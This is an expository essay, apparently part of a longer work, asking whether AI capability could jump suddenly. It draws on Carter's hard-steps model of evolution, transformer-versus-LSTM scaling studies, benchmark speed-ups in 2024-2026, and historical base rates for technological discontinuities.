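Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the possibility that it evolves on one in 10^1000 of them. In either case, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced it, so our own existence cannot simply be counted as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. This bias affects only evidence about what observers need in order to exist. People could have evolved on a planet without echolocation, so finding it on Earth is ordinary evidence that it is not rare.

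### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this bias to explain why humans appeared so late. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion years. Evolution and the ageing of a star are different processes, and there is no obvious reason for them to take similar amounts of time. Carter favoured the explanation that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would tend to produce it late. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.

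Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* steps in a fixed order within a habitable window of length *T*, and that each step is "hard", meaning that its average wait is much longer than *T*. If the average waits are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the chance of completing all the steps by time *t* is approximately

P(t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! × w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)

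Observers exist only where all the steps were finished by time *T*. Among those planets, the share that finished by time *t* is

P(t) / P(T) ≈ (t/T)ⁿ

The steps are *T*/(*n* + 1) apart on average, however hard each one was, and the same average interval remains after the last step.

With five steps in 5.5 billion years, the expected spacing is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years, so the steps occur on average after 0.9, 1.8, 2.8, 3.7 and 4.6 billion years. If the average wait for each step is 50 billion years, about one planet in 8 million completes all five. Making one step a thousand times harder lowers that to one in 8 billion but does not change the expected dates.

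Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. The easy locks take their usual few seconds or minutes. The locks that normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours each take about a quarter of an hour on average, because all five had to open within the hour. A lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as these, so we can't tell from the recorded times which of the hard locks was hardest.

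The dates are also a weak test of whether there were hard steps. In the five-step example, the standard deviation of each gap is about 0.8 billion years, nearly as large as the average gap. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the prediction, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years. These gaps are more regular than the model would usually produce, perhaps because some researchers have required the steps on the list to be evenly spaced.

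The estimated number of hard steps depends on how much time Earth has left. Carter first assumed another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. He later assumed only about a billion, and now estimates between four and eight steps and suggests six. Only the last of the six, the arrival of human civilisation, concerns intelligence.

### Rare events or late opportunities

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reversed Carter's calculation by fixing the number of transitions and estimating the average wait for each from the dates of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They began by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years. The table shows how the dates changed the probabilities they gave to three statements about Earth.

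| Chance of all four transitions while Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in a trillion trillion | 71% | 11% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare. The dates of the evolutionary transitions rule out very short average waits, but they fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion trillion. The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends heavily on the longest wait allowed at the start. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the limits needed to reverse their result are unreasonably low. With three transitions, for instance, each average wait would have to be capped at about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence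 is better than one in ten. No measurement supports that cap or the much higher one they use.

They would abandon the view that life is extremely improbable if we found a second, unrelated origin of life, or evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable. Finding cells with nuclei from 3 billion years ago would not change their minds. Their model predicts that planets around red dwarf stars are unsuitable for complex life. These stars last about a trillion years, so if their planets were as suitable as Earth, nearly all observers should live there.

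Mills and colleagues argue that an event that seems to have happened only once was not necessarily improbable, because evidence of other origins may have disappeared. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a structure for photosynthesis only once, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done it separately about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody would have recognised the second origin.

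The first lineage to make a transition may also prevent others from making it. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among hominins or other primates, with our ancestors driving the rest to extinction. Researchers still debate whether our ancestors caused the extinction of the Neanderthals.

Low oxygen may also explain why humans appeared so late in Earth's history. People need at least half of today's level of oxygen, which the atmosphere has reliably contained for only about 400 million years. If Earth has been habitable for humans since then and remains so for another billion years, humans appeared less than a third of the way through that period, and hard steps are not needed to explain the timing.

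Carter answers that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may itself have depended on a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise may have been only a matter of time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last transitions were impossible until oxygen levels rose. Short waits became more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that intelligence had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. This figure again depends on their starting assumptions.

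Observations of other planets could help settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on old Earth-like planets, whereas most such planets should show neither if the steps were hard. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. They explain plausibly how easy steps could produce the same dates, but they have not shown that the steps were easy.

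Neither side's evidence supports a jump in intelligence. Carter's model assumes that each step is a single event, so it cannot test whether the steps were abrupt. Observer selection can also make a history look more abrupt than evolution usually is. If disasters can undo a step, a lineage that completes the sequence will tend to have taken the remaining steps quickly, before the next disaster. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to include such setbacks.

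### How hard intelligence is to build

Shulman and Bostrom apply these ideas to an old argument for AI, that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. One version of the argument proposes rerunning evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knew whether that would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. AI developers have since made great progress by training networks on human text, without repeating evolution.

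The broader version is only that the problem cannot be too difficult if evolution solved it. Observer selection weakens this inference, but how much depends on an unresolved question about probability. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people are created, 10 for heads or 1,000 for tails, each in a numbered room. Someone in one of the first ten rooms has to guess the result.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people would be after tails, so someone who finds they are in one of those rooms should give heads a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before they see their room number, and seeing that it is one of the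 first ten brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because worlds where it does contain many more observers. It would also reverse Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion. But many people find some of its consequences hard to accept, such as near certainty that the universe is infinite if an infinite universe is possible.

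Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the details of Earth's history matter more. Crows, elephants and octopuses are evidence that evolving a fairly clever animal from a primitive nervous system is not extremely hard. The time Earth has left also limits the number of hard steps. If 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion years have passed, only (4.4/5.5)^7, or 21%, of successful planets with seven hard steps would have finished this early. With 20 steps, only about 1% would have.

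Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about six million years ago. If there were five hard steps in total, the chance that the last two fell within six million years of each other is about 0.5%. This counts against the idea that human intelligence required a long series of lucky breakthroughs after the split. It is compatible with one improbable breakthrough, as Yudkowsky's argument might suggest, or with none.

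The most important uncertainty is whether the worm-like ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend. Shulman notes in a set of slides that it may have been, and that observer selection could hide how lucky this was. On other planets, a less adaptable design might have evolved first and filled the available niches, leaving no room for a better one. The intelligence of octopuses and crows doesn't rule this out, because they inherited the same ancestral system as humans. Engineers could also get stuck with a design that is hard to extend, although they can abandon it far more easily than evolution can.

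## Whether new architectures have made AI capability jump

Researchers cannot tell from fossils how quickly a new kind of brain changed what animals could do, but they can measure AI models directly. They know when each model came out, and they can retrain an old design on the same text as a new one and compare the results. Working out what caused an improvement is harder, because a new model usually combines several changes, such as a different architecture, more compute, better data, a new training method or more useful tools. To find out what the architecture contributed, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

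### From recurrent networks to transformers

Researchers know most about the move from LSTMs to transformers. In an early comparison, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size but did worse on later tokens. This would be expected, because an LSTM has to store what it has read in a fixed-size state.

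Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the effect of algorithmic improvements of all kinds from the published results of hundreds of language models. They extended a scaling law so that the same amount of compute has a greater effect each year. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023. They credited the transformer with a 60-fold reduction. But the halving time could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the total reduction would have been less than a hundredfold. They also found that growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did.

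A survey of past models cannot easily separate the effects of algorithms and compute, because models with newer algorithms also tended to use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress about tenfold. In that paper, Hans Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by training both designs themselves.

They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, with the same tokens and the same procedure for choosing the learning rate. They then fitted the scaling law L = E + a/C^b, where L is loss and C is compute, to the best results at each level of compute, with the irreducible loss E set at 1.9. The exponent *b* was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the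 exponent. The transformer's advantage can be measured by how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. With these exponents, that multiple grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the modern transformer's compute.

The models were tiny; the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about 65,000 times as many, which was their figure for a leading model in 2023. They also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage because it is best at using distant text. On the other hand, few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

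### A benefit that grows with scale

A difference in exponents can be easy to miss when a new design first appears. Suppose error falls as compute to the power −0.045 in an old design and −0.050 in a new one, and both designs have the same error at some starting level of compute.

| Compute, relative to the start | Error, old design | Error, new design | Extra compute the old design needs to match the new |
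|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.2 times |
| 1 million | 0.54 | 0.50 | 4.6 times |
| 10 billion | 0.36 | 0.32 | 13 times |

The last column follows from setting the errors equal. If the new design uses *c* times the starting compute, the old one needs c^(0.050/0.045) times that starting amount, which is c^(1/9) times as much as the new design uses. A researcher who tested both designs at the start would find no difference. The new design's advantage grows as developers build larger models, so it changes what they can reach later without a sudden drop in error at any point.

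*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more extreme version, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where *A* is the quality of the algorithm and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 100 achieves nothing while *T* stays at 10. Once *T* also reaches 100, capability is 10,000, compared with 1,000 under the old algorithm. The paper draws the consequence for AI that does AI research, which is that even a great leap in algorithms would have to wait for enough compute to exploit it.

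The real transformer combined an immediate gain with a change in potential. In the smaller experiments, it already needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the saving was about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so that saving equals roughly three years of growth. This is a considerable lead in AI, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires to count a jump. A developer would also have gained all three years at once only by adopting the new design at full scale straight away.

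### How much of the progress was architectural

By 2023 the estimated saving over an LSTM had reached 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the table shows each one's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Saving in compute by 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

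The second row is a change of training method. After 2020, many developers followed advice to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that training data should grow as fast as model size.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress looks more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. If they are right, this is the best quantitative support for the idea that architecture matters most, but it rests on a single change of architecture and a long extrapolation. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain across that range, so that finding is more secure than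 the estimated size of the saving.

The saving from the transformer also accumulated over several years. Most of the 352-fold saving came after the design changed, as companies spent more on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the causation may partly run the other way, with developers choosing algorithms that suit large models because they were already scaling up. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, researchers might have looked for ideas that work better in small models.

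Even the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline design. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of such models trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always about twice theirs. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would be projecting the benefit of one past invention and might mistake it for a stream of new ones.

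Better training data has also contributed to progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, all of them transformers. The text collections ranged from about nine billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit to much larger and better filtered web scrapes. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were largely independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

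These figures leave out the arrival of the transformer, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Large networks are prone to unstable training and running out of memory, problems that small ones avoid. Much of the research on models removed such obstacles, so its main benefit was letting developers use more compute. Careful filtering of training text may also help small models more than large ones, which have more capacity to absorb poorer text. An experiment at 10^19 operations cannot measure either effect well.

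Older evidence points to steady improvement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulation and software for solving two kinds of mathematical problems. Gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and progress was usually fairly smooth. Grace thought these estimates were optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure fields that are advancing quickly. None of those fields went through a change quite like the move to transformers, so the survey is a better guide to how algorithms usually improve than to what a rare new architecture can do.

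### Abilities that seem to emerge suddenly

All these studies measure average performance, which could rise smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have, and called them emergent. On some tests, such as arithmetic with several digits, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then climbed steeply, and the small models' results did not indicate that this would happen.

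Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the steepness often comes from how researchers score the test. A test that gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit can hide years of steady improvement. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where a single mistake ruins a ten-step task, and the table extends that example.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing ten steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
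|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 69 |

The last column grows fastest. Each time the error rate halves, the model can manage tasks about twice as long.

Schaeffer argues convincingly that someone tracking accuracy per step could have predicted the rise in the final score. The argument is less convincing as a reason to call the rise unreal, because partial success is often worthless. A program that gets nine of the ten steps of a payroll transfer right still pays no one. For people who depend on the result, usefulness rose sharply even though the underlying skill improved gradually.

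The argument also doesn't show that every sudden gain disappears under a finer measure. Training involves chance, so one model might learn a general method for multiplication while another of the same size never does. If the probability of learning it rises gradually from 10% to 90% as models grow, an experimenter who trains one model at each size could see a sudden leap, while one who trains a hundred at each size would see a gradual rise in the share that succeed. Even then, the individual models that learned the method would differ sharply from those that didn't.

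Emergent abilities are poor evidence that new architectures make AI capability jump, even if these abilities do appear suddenly. Researchers found them by making models of the same general design larger, so any real jump would have happened without a new architecture.

### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get round the problem of a single misleading test by combining dozens of benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

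1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and another to 88%. Because all the questions share a scale, the index can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2025 even though they took different tests.

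Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models such as o1.

The date of the break partly reflects a slow year beforehand. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-4 reached 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model in April 2024, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3. The uncertainty on GPT-4's score runs from about 115 to 133, so the year may not have been slow. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 135.2 in September 2024, about three points above the previous best. The full version of o1 scored 142.3 three months later. That seven-point gain would have taken more than ten months at the old rate, so it looks like a modest jump within a longer speed-up.

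Epoch AI tested this impression in a report of April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, to the early scores on each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later scores. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. By this analysis, AI capability both jumped and began to improve faster in 2024, although on any one measure several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well.

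No new architecture is publicly known to have caused the acceleration. Reasoning models are transformers with more reinforcement learning and more compute when answering, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes because they arrived within a few months of each other. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three unrelated tests would be.

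One of the three measures is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how many hours a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about one of METR's updates, reports that the horizon used to double every seven months and has doubled about every three and a half months for models released since 2024. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about three hours at the old rate and eleven at the new one. Epoch AI's own estimate is a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

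This speed-up seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were far less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the measurements are also becoming more difficult.

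The table of steps suggests how a horizon can double repeatedly without any new mechanism. If a model's error rate per step halves every seven months, its horizon doubles every seven months. For the horizon to double every three and a half months, the error rate has to halve every three and a half months, and reinforcement learning on long tasks could plausibly achieve that with an ordinary transformer.

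### One speed-up or two

A 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 break in the record of the best model was a break for OpenAI, which then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If two independent causes had each doubled the field's pace, it would now be moving at four times the original rate, but each company has doubled its pace only once. The comment therefore suggests that Anthropic experienced the same speed-up as OpenAI, from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, about a year later.

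METR reached a different view after Anthropic gave it access to internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities have advanced since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI systems doing AI research.

A third possibility is that a larger model produced a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the scores and found that they fit a jump quite well when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope. dprkay guessed the identity of some of the models on the graph, because METR could not name them all.

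Training method, help from AI and model size are all plausible causes, and none of them is an architecture. The late arrival of reinforcement learning should produce a one-time gain, while help from AI could keep increasing as the models improve. A few more data points for both companies would therefore help distinguish these causes more than further analysis of the existing ones.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

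Pachocki's published figures measure the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have had pretraining but not reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration in these figures. If the losses are in natural logarithms, this means that perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 14% a year since.

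Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that have to meet at the bend. Such a fit can represent a speed-up but not a jump, so it can't show which one happened. Some public evidence supports gw's comment, which attributes the change to delayed work. The comment cites a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which was long enough for OpenAI to scale up in stages with compute it already had. If this explanation is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the gains from the delayed work are used up.

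Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He cautions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, and that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

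Over the same years, the index score of OpenAI's models rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 152.0 for GPT-5.2. The base model's predictions barely improved, which is strong evidence that later training and longer reasoning produced most of the gain. In 2026 the pattern seems to have reversed. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds that OpenAI's loss has broken its trend, while the ECI and a similar index of METR's own have not. METR offers the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, in which case a better base model might gain less from long reasoning than its loss would suggest.

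The faster fall in loss is therefore either a speed-up or a delayed jump. It has not yet produced a matching change in the broad indices. OpenAI has not publicly identified a new architecture as the cause, and larger models, better data or an undisclosed change of design could each lower the loss in the same way.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic recent scores are on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%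 on the standard setup.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose suddenly, by about 70 points in eight months, but this does not show that the models' ability jumped. In item response theory, a model whose ability grows at a constant rate scores near zero for a long time, then rises quickly through the middle of the scale and levels off near the maximum. Steady growth in ability can therefore produce a sudden rise in scores. To identify a jump in ability, a researcher would need the scores of the models in between and an earlier trend to compare them with. ARC-AGI-3 was too new to have an earlier trend.

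GPT-6.2 scored almost 30 points higher with a different setup, though its architecture and weights were unchanged. Tools and the way a tester presents a problem can therefore change a score as much as many people would expect from a new generation of models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly credited its result to a new architecture, and the two companies reached similar scores on the standard setup within the same month. If a single secret invention were responsible, both would have had to make it at nearly the same time.

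### What secrecy hides and open models reveal

Outsiders can rarely do better than this kind of inference, and even those who are shown internal evidence may be unable to publish much of it. METR saw such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the question.

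Kaplan has since released a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which makes it possible to compare trends at two companies. But a loss curve combines the effects of architecture, data, model size and compute. If a company halved its error with a new design and twice the data, its curve would not show how much of the improvement came from the design.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have to reveal the architecture because nobody could run the model without it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an architecture, since DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model in reasoning. In Epoch AI's table, the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 141.7. The margins of error just overlap, but R1 scores higher, as one would expect if the training method can raise the score without a change in architecture.

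Open models also help test whether a hidden architecture caused the 2024 speed-up at closed companies. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. Seven months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that scored 145.3. It is a mixture-of-experts transformer, so a known architecture was enough to reach o1's level soon afterwards, whatever architecture o1 used. This test is weaker for the models of late 2026, because open models have had less time to catch up with them.

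Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open models to separate the effect of pretraining from that of everything after it. He compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well and found that their index scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). About half of recent progress in open models therefore seems to come from outside pretraining. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture. Ivanov is unsure whether it also applies to closed models.

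Architectures have still changed in this period. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear mix full and linear attention, which saves compute on long texts. Mixtures of experts also save compute, about twofold by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Nothing published so far shows that either change produced a jump in ability. They could still matter more later, as loops did in the theory of brain transitions, if the savings on long texts let developers train skills that previously took too much compute.

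Public evidence cannot rule out that a closed model uses an unannounced architecture, or that a project is developing something like the new paradigm Byrnes expects. A developer could measure how much a new architecture contributes by training its old one with its latest data and methods and comparing the two at several sizes. Doing this at full scale would be very expensive. Small experiments would cost much less, but they would underestimate the new architecture's advantage if it grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

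## How far past transitions can support a forecast

A forecaster can use past transitions to estimate a base rate, fit a curve, or support a proposed mechanism. The base rate is the share of similar cases in which progress jumped. The curve runs through the dates of past milestones and extends into the future. The mechanism explains why earlier transitions happened, so the forecaster can check whether the same conditions hold in AI.

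### Base rates from past technology

AI Impacts collected possible jumps in technology from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton a person could clean in a day, and gathered historical figures. They compared each new figure with the level expected from the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine takes it to 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

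Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had a jump of more than ten years. Twelve had a jump that was both large, meaning at least a hundred years, and robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that account for all the large, robust jumps. One is the Pyramid of Djoser, which stood 62.5 metres high when the tallest earlier structure was about 13 metres. Another is the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried short messages that had previously taken more than a week by sea.

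The same data give very different base rates depending on the question.

| Question about large, robust jumps | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of trends had at least one? | 32% |
| How many did a trend have per year, on average? | 0.001 |
| What share of new data points produced one? | 1.4% |
| What share of all progress came from them? | 14% |

About 2% is a better starting estimate than 32% for the chance that a trend will jump in the next 20 years, because the 32% figure covers each trend's whole recorded history. Even 2% may be too high, since AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

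Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps, and read enough about each to make a quick judgement. He judged that 12 (24%) had gone through a big jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10% over a technology's lifetime. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the group had already studied eight of the technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust, so the guess of a third seems reasonable.

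Sempere raised the estimate to about 30% for AI, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump, though he says he did not do this in a principled way. A commenter objects that GPT-3 continued a known scaling law, so any jump would have been in spending, not technology.

AI Impacts' study included two AI trends, the rating of the best chess program and the error rate in an image recognition contest. Neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that marks the start of the deep learning era in some histories of AI, won the image contest in 2012. Its result was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend covered just two years.

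A ten-year threshold suits slow technologies better than AI. The compute behind notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a ten-year jump in compute would be a 1.3-million-fold increase. One commenter under Sempere's essay imagined a secret AI project costing a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the projects of the time. The commenter calculated that it would be less than four years ahead of the trend. Such a lead could be an enormous advantage, but it would be too small to count as a jump under the ten-year threshold.

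Another commenter doubts that the distinction is useful at all, because a historian with enough data and hindsight can make almost any development look continuous. The arrival of large foreign ships was sudden for the Aztecs, and a graph that a few specialists had followed for years would not have changed that. This is a good reason to choose a measure that matters to the people who will use the forecast, but measuring is still worthwhile because how sudden a change is for those affected also depends on who was paying attention.

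Grace also observes that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster progress will follow, although Grace says this needs checking.

### Curves through milestones

Other forecasters list the great events of history and extend the pattern of their dates. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known charts of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One uses a list of 27 milestones by the forecaster Theodore Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov separately compiled a list of about 20, starting with the origin of life.

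Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted both lists with the formula

y = C / (t* − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year, t is the date, and C and t* are constants. C is about 2 for both lists. The formula gives one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. At t* the rate becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. The best-fitting t* is 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's.

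Modis and Panov used none of the same sources, and their lists of milestones differ a good deal. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few match. Korotayev takes the agreement between the curves from the two lists as evidence of a real regularity in evolution and history. But if different events produce the same curve, the way people make such lists could also be the cause.

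In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists revolutions separated by gaps that halve each time and shrink to nothing around 2040. He warns that this pattern may come from how history is recorded, since history books may give the same amount of space to the last 100 years, the 100 years before that, the 200 years before that, and so on. He also admits a personal interest in the date, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see the singularity.

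This habit alone would produce Korotayev's formula. Suppose a historian picks events from 100, 200, 400 and 800 years ago. The event from 800 years ago is followed by a gap of 400 years, and the one from 400 years ago by a gap of 200. Each gap is half the event's distance from the present, so the rate of events x years ago is 2/x. That is Korotayev's formula with C equal to 2 and the singularity at the historian's own time. An excellent fit therefore cannot show that history has accelerated.

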